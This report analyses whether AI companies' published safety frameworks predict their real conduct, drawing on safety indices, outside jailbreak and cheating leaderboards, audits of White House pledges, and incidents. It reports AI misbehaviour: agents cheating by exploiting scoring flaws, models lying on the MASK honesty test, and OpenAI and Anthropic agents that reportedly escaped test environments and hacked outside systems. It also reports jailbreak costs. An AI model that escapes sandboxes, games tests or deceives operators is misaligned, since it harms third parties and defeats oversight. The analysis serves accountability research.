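Only two of the 120 possible orderings of five companies would match the Current Harms grades this well, so a random ordering would do so one time in sixty. But SaferAI has four sub-scores, and picking the best match among them makes a chance result more likely. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the two sets of grades are independent, and they may not be.

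The same reviewers may have graded both domains. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how many did, or whether they were more generous to companies they already respected. All seven reviewers also received the full evidence for every domain, so one grading Anthropic on harms could have just read its framework.

Some of the evidence for Current Harms is about policy. The indicator on military use covers the rules a company sets as well as what its systems do, and the panel credited Anthropic in this domain for "good hard red lines around issues such as domestic surveillance". If written commitments like these raise the harms grade, the comparison is partly between one set of documents and another.

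The Information Sharing domain has little to do with frameworks, so it can be used to test for a general halo. It covers, among other things, whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, whether it answered the Institute's survey, and how it lobbies on safety laws. Its correlation with Current Harms is 0.82 across all nine companies, compared with 0.74 for frameworks. Among the five companies with frameworks, the Information Sharing correlation is 1. Answering a survey is unlikely to make a chatbot less harmful, so it seems more likely that some companies get good grades for nearly everything, either because they are more careful or because the panel thinks they are.

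The framework grade correlates more strongly with testing than with harms. Across the nine companies, its correlation with the Risk Assessment grade is 0.95. Risk Assessment covers the dangerous-capability tests a company ran and the access it gave outsiders. The correlation is consistent with companies testing for the risks they name, but also with a halo effect, in which graders' overall impression of a company influences each grade.

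#### Does an earlier framework forecast later harms?

Eight companies appear in both editions of the index, which allows a rough test of whether framework grades predict later Current Harms grades. The correlation between the companies' framework grades in December 2025 and their Current Harms grades in July 2026 is 0.62. Their earlier Current Harms grades are a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.86. After controlling for those earlier grades, the correlation for framework grades falls to 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight companies.

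A company's last harms grade is the best predictor of its next one. The test is biased towards this result because both editions use some of the same benchmarks and facts about each company that change slowly. Seven months is also a short time for a new framework to have an effect.

Looking at changes within each company removes the influence of whatever stays fixed, such as its size or the panel's settled opinion of it. Among the five companies with frameworks, the correlation between the change in framework grade and the change in harms grade is about 0.16. Anthropic rose from C+ to B- on both. Meta rose from D+ to C- on frameworks but fell from D+ to D- on harms. However, the Institute added its indicators on incidents and military use between the two editions, so some of the change in harms grades may come from the new indicators.

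The changes also show that the framework grade only loosely follows a framework's breadth or firmness. Anthropic's grade rose even though the panel's reviewers complained that the company had retreated from its promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated such retreats as the main news of the index. Google DeepMind's grade fell from C+ to C, although the Institute credited the company with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company.

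#### Resources and attention

Company wealth doesn't work very well as a third factor that explains both grades. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and got a D- for harms.

The number of people working on safety, or how much the leadership cares about it, seems a better explanation, but the index doesn't measure either separately from the grades.

The two domains also cover different subjects. Frameworks mostly address catastrophes such as biological attacks. The panel failed xAI on Current Harms largely because people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images, including of minors, and marked Meta down over children's safety. Neither company's framework covers those harms, so extending it to another kind of weapon would not have prevented them. If better frameworks do go with fewer harms of this sort, the most likely reason is that some companies are more careful about both.

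### Companies that did better without a framework

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet both got a C- for Current Harms, higher than Meta (D-) and xAI (F), which have published one. DeepSeek, which also has no framework, got a D-.

The five companies with frameworks averaged 1.48 on Current Harms, compared with 1.03 for the four without. That advantage comes entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other two companies with frameworks, Meta and xAI, averaged 0.35.

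The panel found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and praised its openness about cases where its models had misbehaved, including one in which an AI agent acted without permission. Reviewers thought Alibaba had handled that case properly. Chinese companies must also follow national rules on matters such as content labelling and security assessments before release. The Institute wrote that its rating of both companies largely reflected this regulatory environment. A company can therefore have safeguards because a regulator requires them, without having its own document that explains them.

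Another possible reason is that Meta and xAI both offer chatbots to the users of huge social networks, where weak safeguards quickly lead to public scandals. A company whose models mostly reach businesses and programmers has fewer chances to cause that kind of harm.

The evidence on the Chinese companies is also thin. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Z.ai, released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The benchmark part of the harms grade doesn't depend on disclosure, because outsiders can run the tests, but the record of incidents depends on someone noticing and reporting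 them. A C- for Z.ai may therefore rest on much less information than a C for OpenAI.

A missing framework is not a reliable sign of worse conduct, at least on this measure. This counts against the idea that a missing framework should worry an observer more than a published one should reassure them. That idea depends on the assumption that writing a framework takes little effort for any careful company. In China, where companies show compliance mainly by following official standards, a careful developer may see no reason to write one.

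### Written policies and track records

The Future of Life Institute listed among its main findings that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It was comparing what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public with how the companies behave commercially and what they tell legislators, so the finding doesn't directly address whether published frameworks predict conduct. OpenAI, for example, called for global institutions that could slow AI development but opposed California's SB 53.

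This finding and the high correlation can both be true, because a correlation compares only the order of companies. If every developer did half of what it promised, the one that promised most would still do most, and the ranking by promises would match the ranking by conduct even though no promise was reliable.

The index's evidence on whistleblowing is closer to a real test because it compares companies' policies with their conduct on the same subject. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, and Meta and Google DeepMind shared details or related documents. Reviewers thought several of these had strengths, including anonymous reporting and coverage of safety framework breaches. But they also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The mismatch was sharpest at Meta, which got reasonable marks for the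 quality of its policy while it was enforcing an agreement that barred a critic from disparaging the company.

Here too the record is easier to see at some companies than others. Reviewers found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, none of which has published a whistleblowing policy. Some reviewers gave a little credit for the lack of cases, and others thought there was nothing to evaluate. A clean record could be the result of a bad policy, because employees who have no protected way to complain may not complain at all.

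### What happens when outsiders test the models

Measurements that don't involve the panel are the best check on whether its opinions are driving the result. Several organisations now run the same tests on models from different companies and publish the scores.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards reliably. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counted a model as broken in a risk domain when a single reusable method got it to answer more than three quarters of that domain's harmful requests. In July 2026 it compared four models under identical conditions. It found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 for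 every domain and $24 for cybersecurity alone.

This is the most relevant outside test because it covers the chemical, biological and cyber risks that frameworks address. It suggests that a framework's quality predicts conduct better than its breadth. The Institute's framework grades and SaferAI's risk treatment scores both rank Anthropic and OpenAI above Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind above xAI, which matches the order in the attack results. A count of risk domains would have put Google DeepMind first, because its framework covered five in December 2025, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's covered three each. xAI's framework covered malicious use, including cyberattacks, so naming a risk didn't ensure a working safeguard.

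Four models from four companies is a very small sample. FAR.AI held some attacks back and describes its results as a floor on how vulnerable the models are. A model that survived these tests might fail others, and a skilled attacker would probably do better than the dollar figures suggest.

Another ranking, from the security company F5, matches the framework rankings less closely. In the July 2026 update of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Anthropic's best models scored above 93, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra 84, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 81 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78. Alibaba, which has no framework, therefore came out slightly ahead of OpenAI, whose framework SaferAI ranked second. But GPT-5.5 had scored only 65 in the previous update, and that 13-point jump is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Alibaba, so ranking companies reliably by these scores would take more than one month's results.

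Two more comparisons appeared at the start of December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones. If the tests left out the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would score highest. The index excludes manipulation and bias because the right response is often a matter of judgement. It therefore can't be used to check whether Google DeepMind, which added manipulation to its framework, has become better at preventing it.

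The design also complicates comparisons between companies. Artificial Analysis, which rates AI models, tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. This fairly imitates what an attacker would face, but a company's decision to release its weights can then affect its score as much as its care in training the model. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both publish frameworks and develop models, helped write the list of risks that accompanies the index.

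The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security startup Gray Swan, covers more kinds of behaviour. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models using 17 benchmarks, and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. On its biological weapons benchmark, attackers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9 percent of attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2 percent. The order is the same as in FAR.AI's test, but the gap is much smaller.

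Another of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists the results by company. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent, more than the open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which were also among the worst.

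*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that open-weight models generally did poorly. Nvidia has a framework, while Z.ai has none and Moonshot was not among the twelve companies SaferAI assessed. The three companies' similar results suggest that, for this behaviour, having a framework matters less than how a company builds and releases its models. An Nvidia model was again the easiest of the ranked models to break in Gray Swan's public attack competition in November, which drew about 4,500 participants.

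Google DeepMind's results vary the most. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate InternetUA reports for any company. The same company-wide framework, one of the broadest in the industry, applies to all three models, so it can't explain the nearly eightfold difference between them. Neon is newer than the others and may have had better training.

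## Audits of whether companies kept the promises they signed

Researchers can also look for evidence that a company kept a promise it signed, rather than relying partly on impressions as expert panels do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a pledge that sixteen AI companies made to the US government. Seven signed it in July 2023, before any of them had published a safety framework. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

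The pledge has eight commitments. Companies promised to red-team their own models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learn about risks with governments and each other. They promised to guard their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and can't do. They also promised to research risks to society and to use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

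All sixteen companies signed almost the same text, so the breadth of the pledge can't explain the large differences in how well they kept it. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met 25, or 83 percent, and Apple met four, or 13 percent.

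The sixfold gap is largely due to Apple, which signed a year after the first companies and had only five months before the evidence cutoff. Without Apple, the lowest score is 37 percent and the gap is a little more than twofold, which is still a lot of variation among companies that made the same promises. The study can't rule out an effect of breadth, because no company in it signed a shorter list. But an observer who knew only that a company had signed this broad list would have had little idea how much of it the company could show it had done.

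### How a sentence became a score

The red-teaming commitment shows how the scoring worked. Companies promised to test their models internally and with independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to a list of risks: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that use tools or control physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias. Wang and colleagues turned this into three indicators, one each for internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and covering every risk on the list.

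Google described internal and external red-teaming of its Gemini models, which earned two points. Its tests covered weapons and societal risks but not the effects of tool use, so it missed the third point and scored 67 percent. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and scored zero because it didn't disclose which risks they covered.

Of the sixteen companies that signed a text naming these risks, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all of them. The other fourteen published no evidence that they had tested for every risk. This counts against the best argument for breadth, which is that companies test for the risks they have named. The argument may still hold for frameworks, because a safety team probably pays more attention to a risk it chose itself than to one on a White House list.

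Some of the other commitments were much harder to score. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, and they disagreed roughly a quarter of the time before the whole team settled on a score. The vaguest indicators come from a promise to advance privacy, protect children and empower trust and safety teams. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A vague promise can look well kept because almost any relevant activity satisfies it.

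### Who could show more

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Their average score was 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The table breaks the scores down by commitment.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Other ten |
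|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Share information on risks | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 44% | 0% |

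Early signatories also did better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. But the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, so this is nearly the same comparison as the one between Forum members and other companies. Inflection scored 37 percent, which suggests that signing early doesn't mean much by itself, though it is only one company.

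Part of the Forum members' lead comes from the scoring method, because membership was enough to earn two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that circulates sensitive information about risks. Without those two indicators, the lead shrinks only from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

Company wealth doesn't explain much of the remaining differences in scores. Apple scored 13 percent and Nvidia 50 percent, though they are two of the most valuable companies in the world. Anthropic, which was worth far less in 2024, scored 80 percent.

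A better explanation is that the list suited some companies more than others. The Forum members' lead is largest on rewarding outsiders who report problems, red-teaming, sharing information and protecting model weights, which are mostly tasks for companies that build and run advanced models. Scale AI, which mainly supplies data and testing to other developers, had red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4 and built a benchmark for knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It got no credit for either under the indicator on covering every risk, because neither tested its own product. The first signatories may also have helped shape the list to suit themselves. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), officials negotiated the commitments with AI executives, without public deliberation.

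Fit doesn't fully explain the scores either, because Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI all build models and all scored below 45 percent. Some of the remaining variation could reflect how seriously companies took the pledge. Wang and colleagues lean towards the view that the commitments better matched the first group's existing business practices. If so, those companies may have mostly pledged to do what they were already doing. The study has no scores from before the pledge and no companies that didn't sign it, so it can't show that signing changed any company's behaviour.

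### Undone or undisclosed

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves, so a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on securing model weights. The ambiguity matters most there, because a company has a good reason not to publish details of its defences that could help thieves.

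Some zeros could also mean that the commitment hardly applied. Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, so they had less to guard, although they could still have protected unreleased models. The 17 percent average counts Palantir, which doesn't develop frontier models, as one of eleven zeros. In their detailed results, Wang and colleagues instead gave Palantir full marks by default, which leaves ten zeros and raises the average to 23 percent.

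The scores here also depended on the scorers' judgement. Cohere had written that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it for their role. The scorers gave it no point for restricting access to weights, because cloud infrastructure isn't the same as weights. They gave Google the point, though the recorded reason, that it limits access to necessary personnel, doesn't mention weights either.

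Defaults also inflated the scores for marking AI-generated content. Eight companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically got all four points for this commitment. Palantir also got points by default for the commitment on weights, and the two together made up half of its 14 points. Leaving out the commitment on AI-generated content lowers the average company's score from 53 to 47 percent. A company can thus improve its record by signing a longer list of promises, if some of them would never require it to do anything.

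Secrecy is mostly not a problem in scoring the commitment on public reporting, because the promise was to publish. Scores still ranged from 14 percent for Apple to 100 percent for Anthropic, so companies keeping good work private doesn't explain all the variation. The ranking on this commitment also differs from the overall one, with IBM and Nvidia at 86 percent, ahead of OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta at 71 percent. OpenAI's first place overall depends partly on commitments where it could have been doing more than its rivals or only saying more.

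Auditors can disagree with a company about whether it kept a promise. Meta said that publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits fulfilled its promise to share information. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company had kept each promise, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing.

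The scores are also out of date, since they describe OpenAI when its flagship model was o1 and Anthropic when its flagship was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They are more useful as evidence about how pledges work than as a guide to which company is careful today.

### Did better frameworks go with kept promises?

SaferAI later scored the frameworks of eight of the sixteen companies, which allows a rough comparison. The rank correlation between SaferAI's overall scores and the White House scores is 0.86, but much of that agreement comes from Cohere and Nvidia, which come last on both. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone, the correlation is 0.60. The correlation between the number of risk domains in these five companies' March 2025 frameworks and their White House scores is 0.47.

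Five companies are far too few to distinguish those two figures from each other or from zero. The 0.86 doesn't measure how well frameworks predict later conduct, because most of them were published after collection of the White House evidence ended. Companies also earn points on both scores for writing things down, so a good policy team could raise both.

### The promise to publish a framework

The simplest promise to check is the one to publish a framework. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to show that they were developing AI responsibly "by publishing a safety framework" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty.

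Twelve of the twenty have published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| Result | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something short of one | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

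IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework.

Size also doesn't separate the companies that published a framework from those that didn't. Magic, a small startup, published one, while IBM and Samsung didn't. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published one, so the companies that could document more of the White House pledge also kept this promise.

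The number of companies with a published safety framework has barely changed since the deadline. Twelve companies had published at least a draft by March 2025, though xAI's final version came late, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. The companies that missed the deadline seem to have faced little pressure to catch up. The leading developers kept revising their frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the newer versions as fuller but with "weak teeth".

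Counting twelve of the twenty signatories as having kept the pledge is also generous. On a strict reading, hardly any has kept all of it, because the pledge specified some of what a framework should contain. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Yet some of the twelve frameworks lack capability thresholds or conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25 percent on stating how much risk is too much.

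### When the promise changes before the audit

One big advantage of the White House pledge for an auditor is that no signatory could rewrite it alone, whereas companies can rewrite their own frameworks whenever they like. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a promise.

For 64 percent of the changes that mattered, companies didn't explain in their own accounts of the revision what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30 percent if a general mention of the topic counts as an explanation. Companies left 70 percent of weakened promises unexplained, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. Anthropic is a partial exception because, since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has published marked-up copies that show every edit.

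Zhu's numbers probably overstate weakening, because the coding rules count a change that both strengthens and weakens a framework as a weakening. An AI system also did the first round of coding, and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. Even a much lower figure would be a problem for audits, because an auditor who checks a company against its current framework will miss any promise the company has already dropped.

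Companies have kept signing new pledges. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point plan with the White House that includes independent audits. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in early December several developers signed ten principles that a British foundation had drafted. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both. In a year or two, an auditor could compare how well these four companies keep a short list and a long one, but the lists contain different commitments, so it would be hard to attribute any difference to length alone.

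## Incidents: what happened when a framework met a release decision

Only a few release decisions have tested a safety framework in public. In most of them, the company and its critics disagree about what the company had promised, so the exact wording matters.

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, xAI published a risk management framework that required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" for deploying a system (xAI, 2025). MASK is a set of 1,000 questions. A tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, asks it separately what it believes, and counts how often it contradicts that belief. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie on 49 percent of the questions and still pass.

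xAI also published its framework more than three months late. The February 2025 draft applied only to future models "not currently in development" and promised an updated version within three months. According to Dataconomy, the Midas Project put that deadline at May 10.

Six days after the final version came out, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for that model. xAI released the model anyway. It did not mention the limit, but said the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and it didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

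Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, criticised the limit and the release in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. He later told The Information, for *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), that xAI was trying to violate its policy quietly. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous as a coding agent, because it acts as well as talks. xAI also undercut the excuse in its own model card, where it explained that it ran its usual tests because people can use the model as a general-purpose chatbot through its developer interface.

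This is the clearest breach on record, because the framework made no exception for coding models and both the limit and the result came from xAI. The precise wording made the breach visible but did not prevent the release.

xAI's next major model passed, though barely. Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate of 49%", which would mean that it lied on 51 percent of the questions and failed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that the figure runs the other way, and 49 percent is the dishonesty rate.

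| Model | Lied on MASK | Went along with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | 23% |

With 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score by about three points in either direction, so a repeat of the test might have put Grok 4.1 Thinking over the limit. The sycophancy rate, shown in the last column, roughly tripled. xAI also lists sycophancy as a sign of loss-of-control risk but set no limit for it.

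The August framework's only other numerical limit was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests when users asked directly, and 20 percent when they added text designed to fool it. The 20 percent doesn't prove a breach, because the model might still refuse some requests that the filter misses. But the framework didn't specify which of these conditions counts, so even with a numerical limit, the company could choose a test that its model passes.

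xAI's framework of December 2025 kept both limits and still had no exception for coding models. Then, in June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced it with a version that names four risk domains instead of two and contains neither limit. xAI now promises to go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, without giving a figure for what is acceptable. Another model that lied on 71.9 percent of the MASK questions wouldn't clearly break any clause in it.

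The number of categories in xAI's framework doubled, but the only new domain was harmful manipulation, because the old category of malicious use already covered CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. An observer who scored only breadth would have counted the revision as an improvement, even though it also removed the only numbers anyone had been able to hold xAI to.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High on cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that works against its developer, for example by deceiving its operators or sabotaging research.

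In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding or other model that it treated as High on cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of the model's use inside the company, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report that its framework describes.

OpenAI argued that it didn't need those safeguards yet. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

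*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and thereby violating the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

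The critics' reading fits the wording of the requirement, which doesn't mention autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the document from when it was new, also treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguard, because the neighbouring cell, which explains the risk, describes what a model could do "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The critics' reading seems stronger. Another table in the framework already suggests a misalignment report for any High-rated model with long-range autonomy, so the separate line for cybersecurity would add very little on OpenAI's reading.

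OpenAI's reading also depends on a condition about long-range autonomy, but it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The evidence from outside testers was mixed. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model failed to complete any of its multi-stage attack scenarios and was weak at long-horizon planning. The US government's AI testing centre, whose findings appear in OpenAI's system card, saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work.

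OpenAI treated these two uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't show that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but it applied the High rating because it couldn't rule that capability out. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to act. OpenAI already had the safeguards that the cybersecurity rating required, but it was still building the ones that the same precaution on autonomy would have required.

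OpenAI interpreted its own clause in its own favour in the document that accompanied the release. Nothing required an outside body to settle the dispute before the launch.

### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI's argument about autonomy became much harder to make five months later, in July 2026, when the company disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a closed test environment. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly worked on their own for days.

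The relevant clause this time was the one for Critical, the highest rating. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. A model counts as Critical on cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
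- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) reported that several critics thought the models had qualified as Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

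Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he conceded that the phrase about all severity levels was open to dispute. That phrase belongs only to the first condition. The second depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether this was a new kind of attack, and the framework defines neither term. OpenAI's written promise to stop was tied to a definition that even a successful attack on another company didn't clearly meet, and the next month OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

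Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Its voluntary policy no longer tracks cyberattacks as a separate risk or contains a general promise to pause. Critics therefore had much less text to compare with Anthropic's behaviour, even though the incidents were similar. This difference between the two documents doesn't show which company was more careful.

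Both companies had named the relevant risks somewhere in their documents. OpenAI's framework mentions models that could get around "sandboxing", the practice of confining a program to a closed environment. This type of failure occurred even though OpenAI had foreseen it quite accurately.

### Google's Deep Think update

The dispute over Deep Think was about when an assessment is due, not about a missing kind of risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers five kinds of risk, more than most frameworks. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first release, and later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

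On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses much more computing power on each question. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The standard model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 31.1 percent. Google published no new safety results with the update.

When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run extra safety tests that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the new Deep Think turned out to be a way of running that model. Gallagher concludes that for seven days people appear to have been using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor. Gemini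 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, a fact Google could cite in its defense, but its performance could still have materially increased.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google while people still thought that Deep Think used the old model. He argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could get similar results from Gemini 3 Pro, so developers should measure what a model can do at a given level of spending instead of testing each new mode. Zvi Mowshowitz replied persuasively in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) that Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro under those conditions at release if outsiders could already match Deep Think, and should have tested Deep Think separately if they couldn't. Brown's argument also became much weaker once the new model appeared, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent without Deep Think, which showed that most of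 the gain had come from a better model.

The eventual results were reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think, in which the model reached none of the framework's critical levels. Deep Think did considerably worse than the standard mode on cyberattacks once Google DeepMind accounted for its higher running costs. On AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 times the human reference score, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro but still below the alert threshold.

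Google may therefore have kept its promise. The clause requires an assessment but doesn't require Google to publish it before the release. Google says it ran tests, but outsiders can't check when it ran them or what they covered. The clause also gives no figure for a material increase, so Google could argue that even a jump of more than 50 points on a reasoning test didn't trigger the requirement.

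Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, reports that the new version introduces "material capability change assessments" to decide whether a model's capabilities have increased enough to need reassessment. This gives the disputed judgement a name and a procedure, but knowing how large a change counts would help an outsider more.

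### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a clause by removing it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that commitment.

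Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

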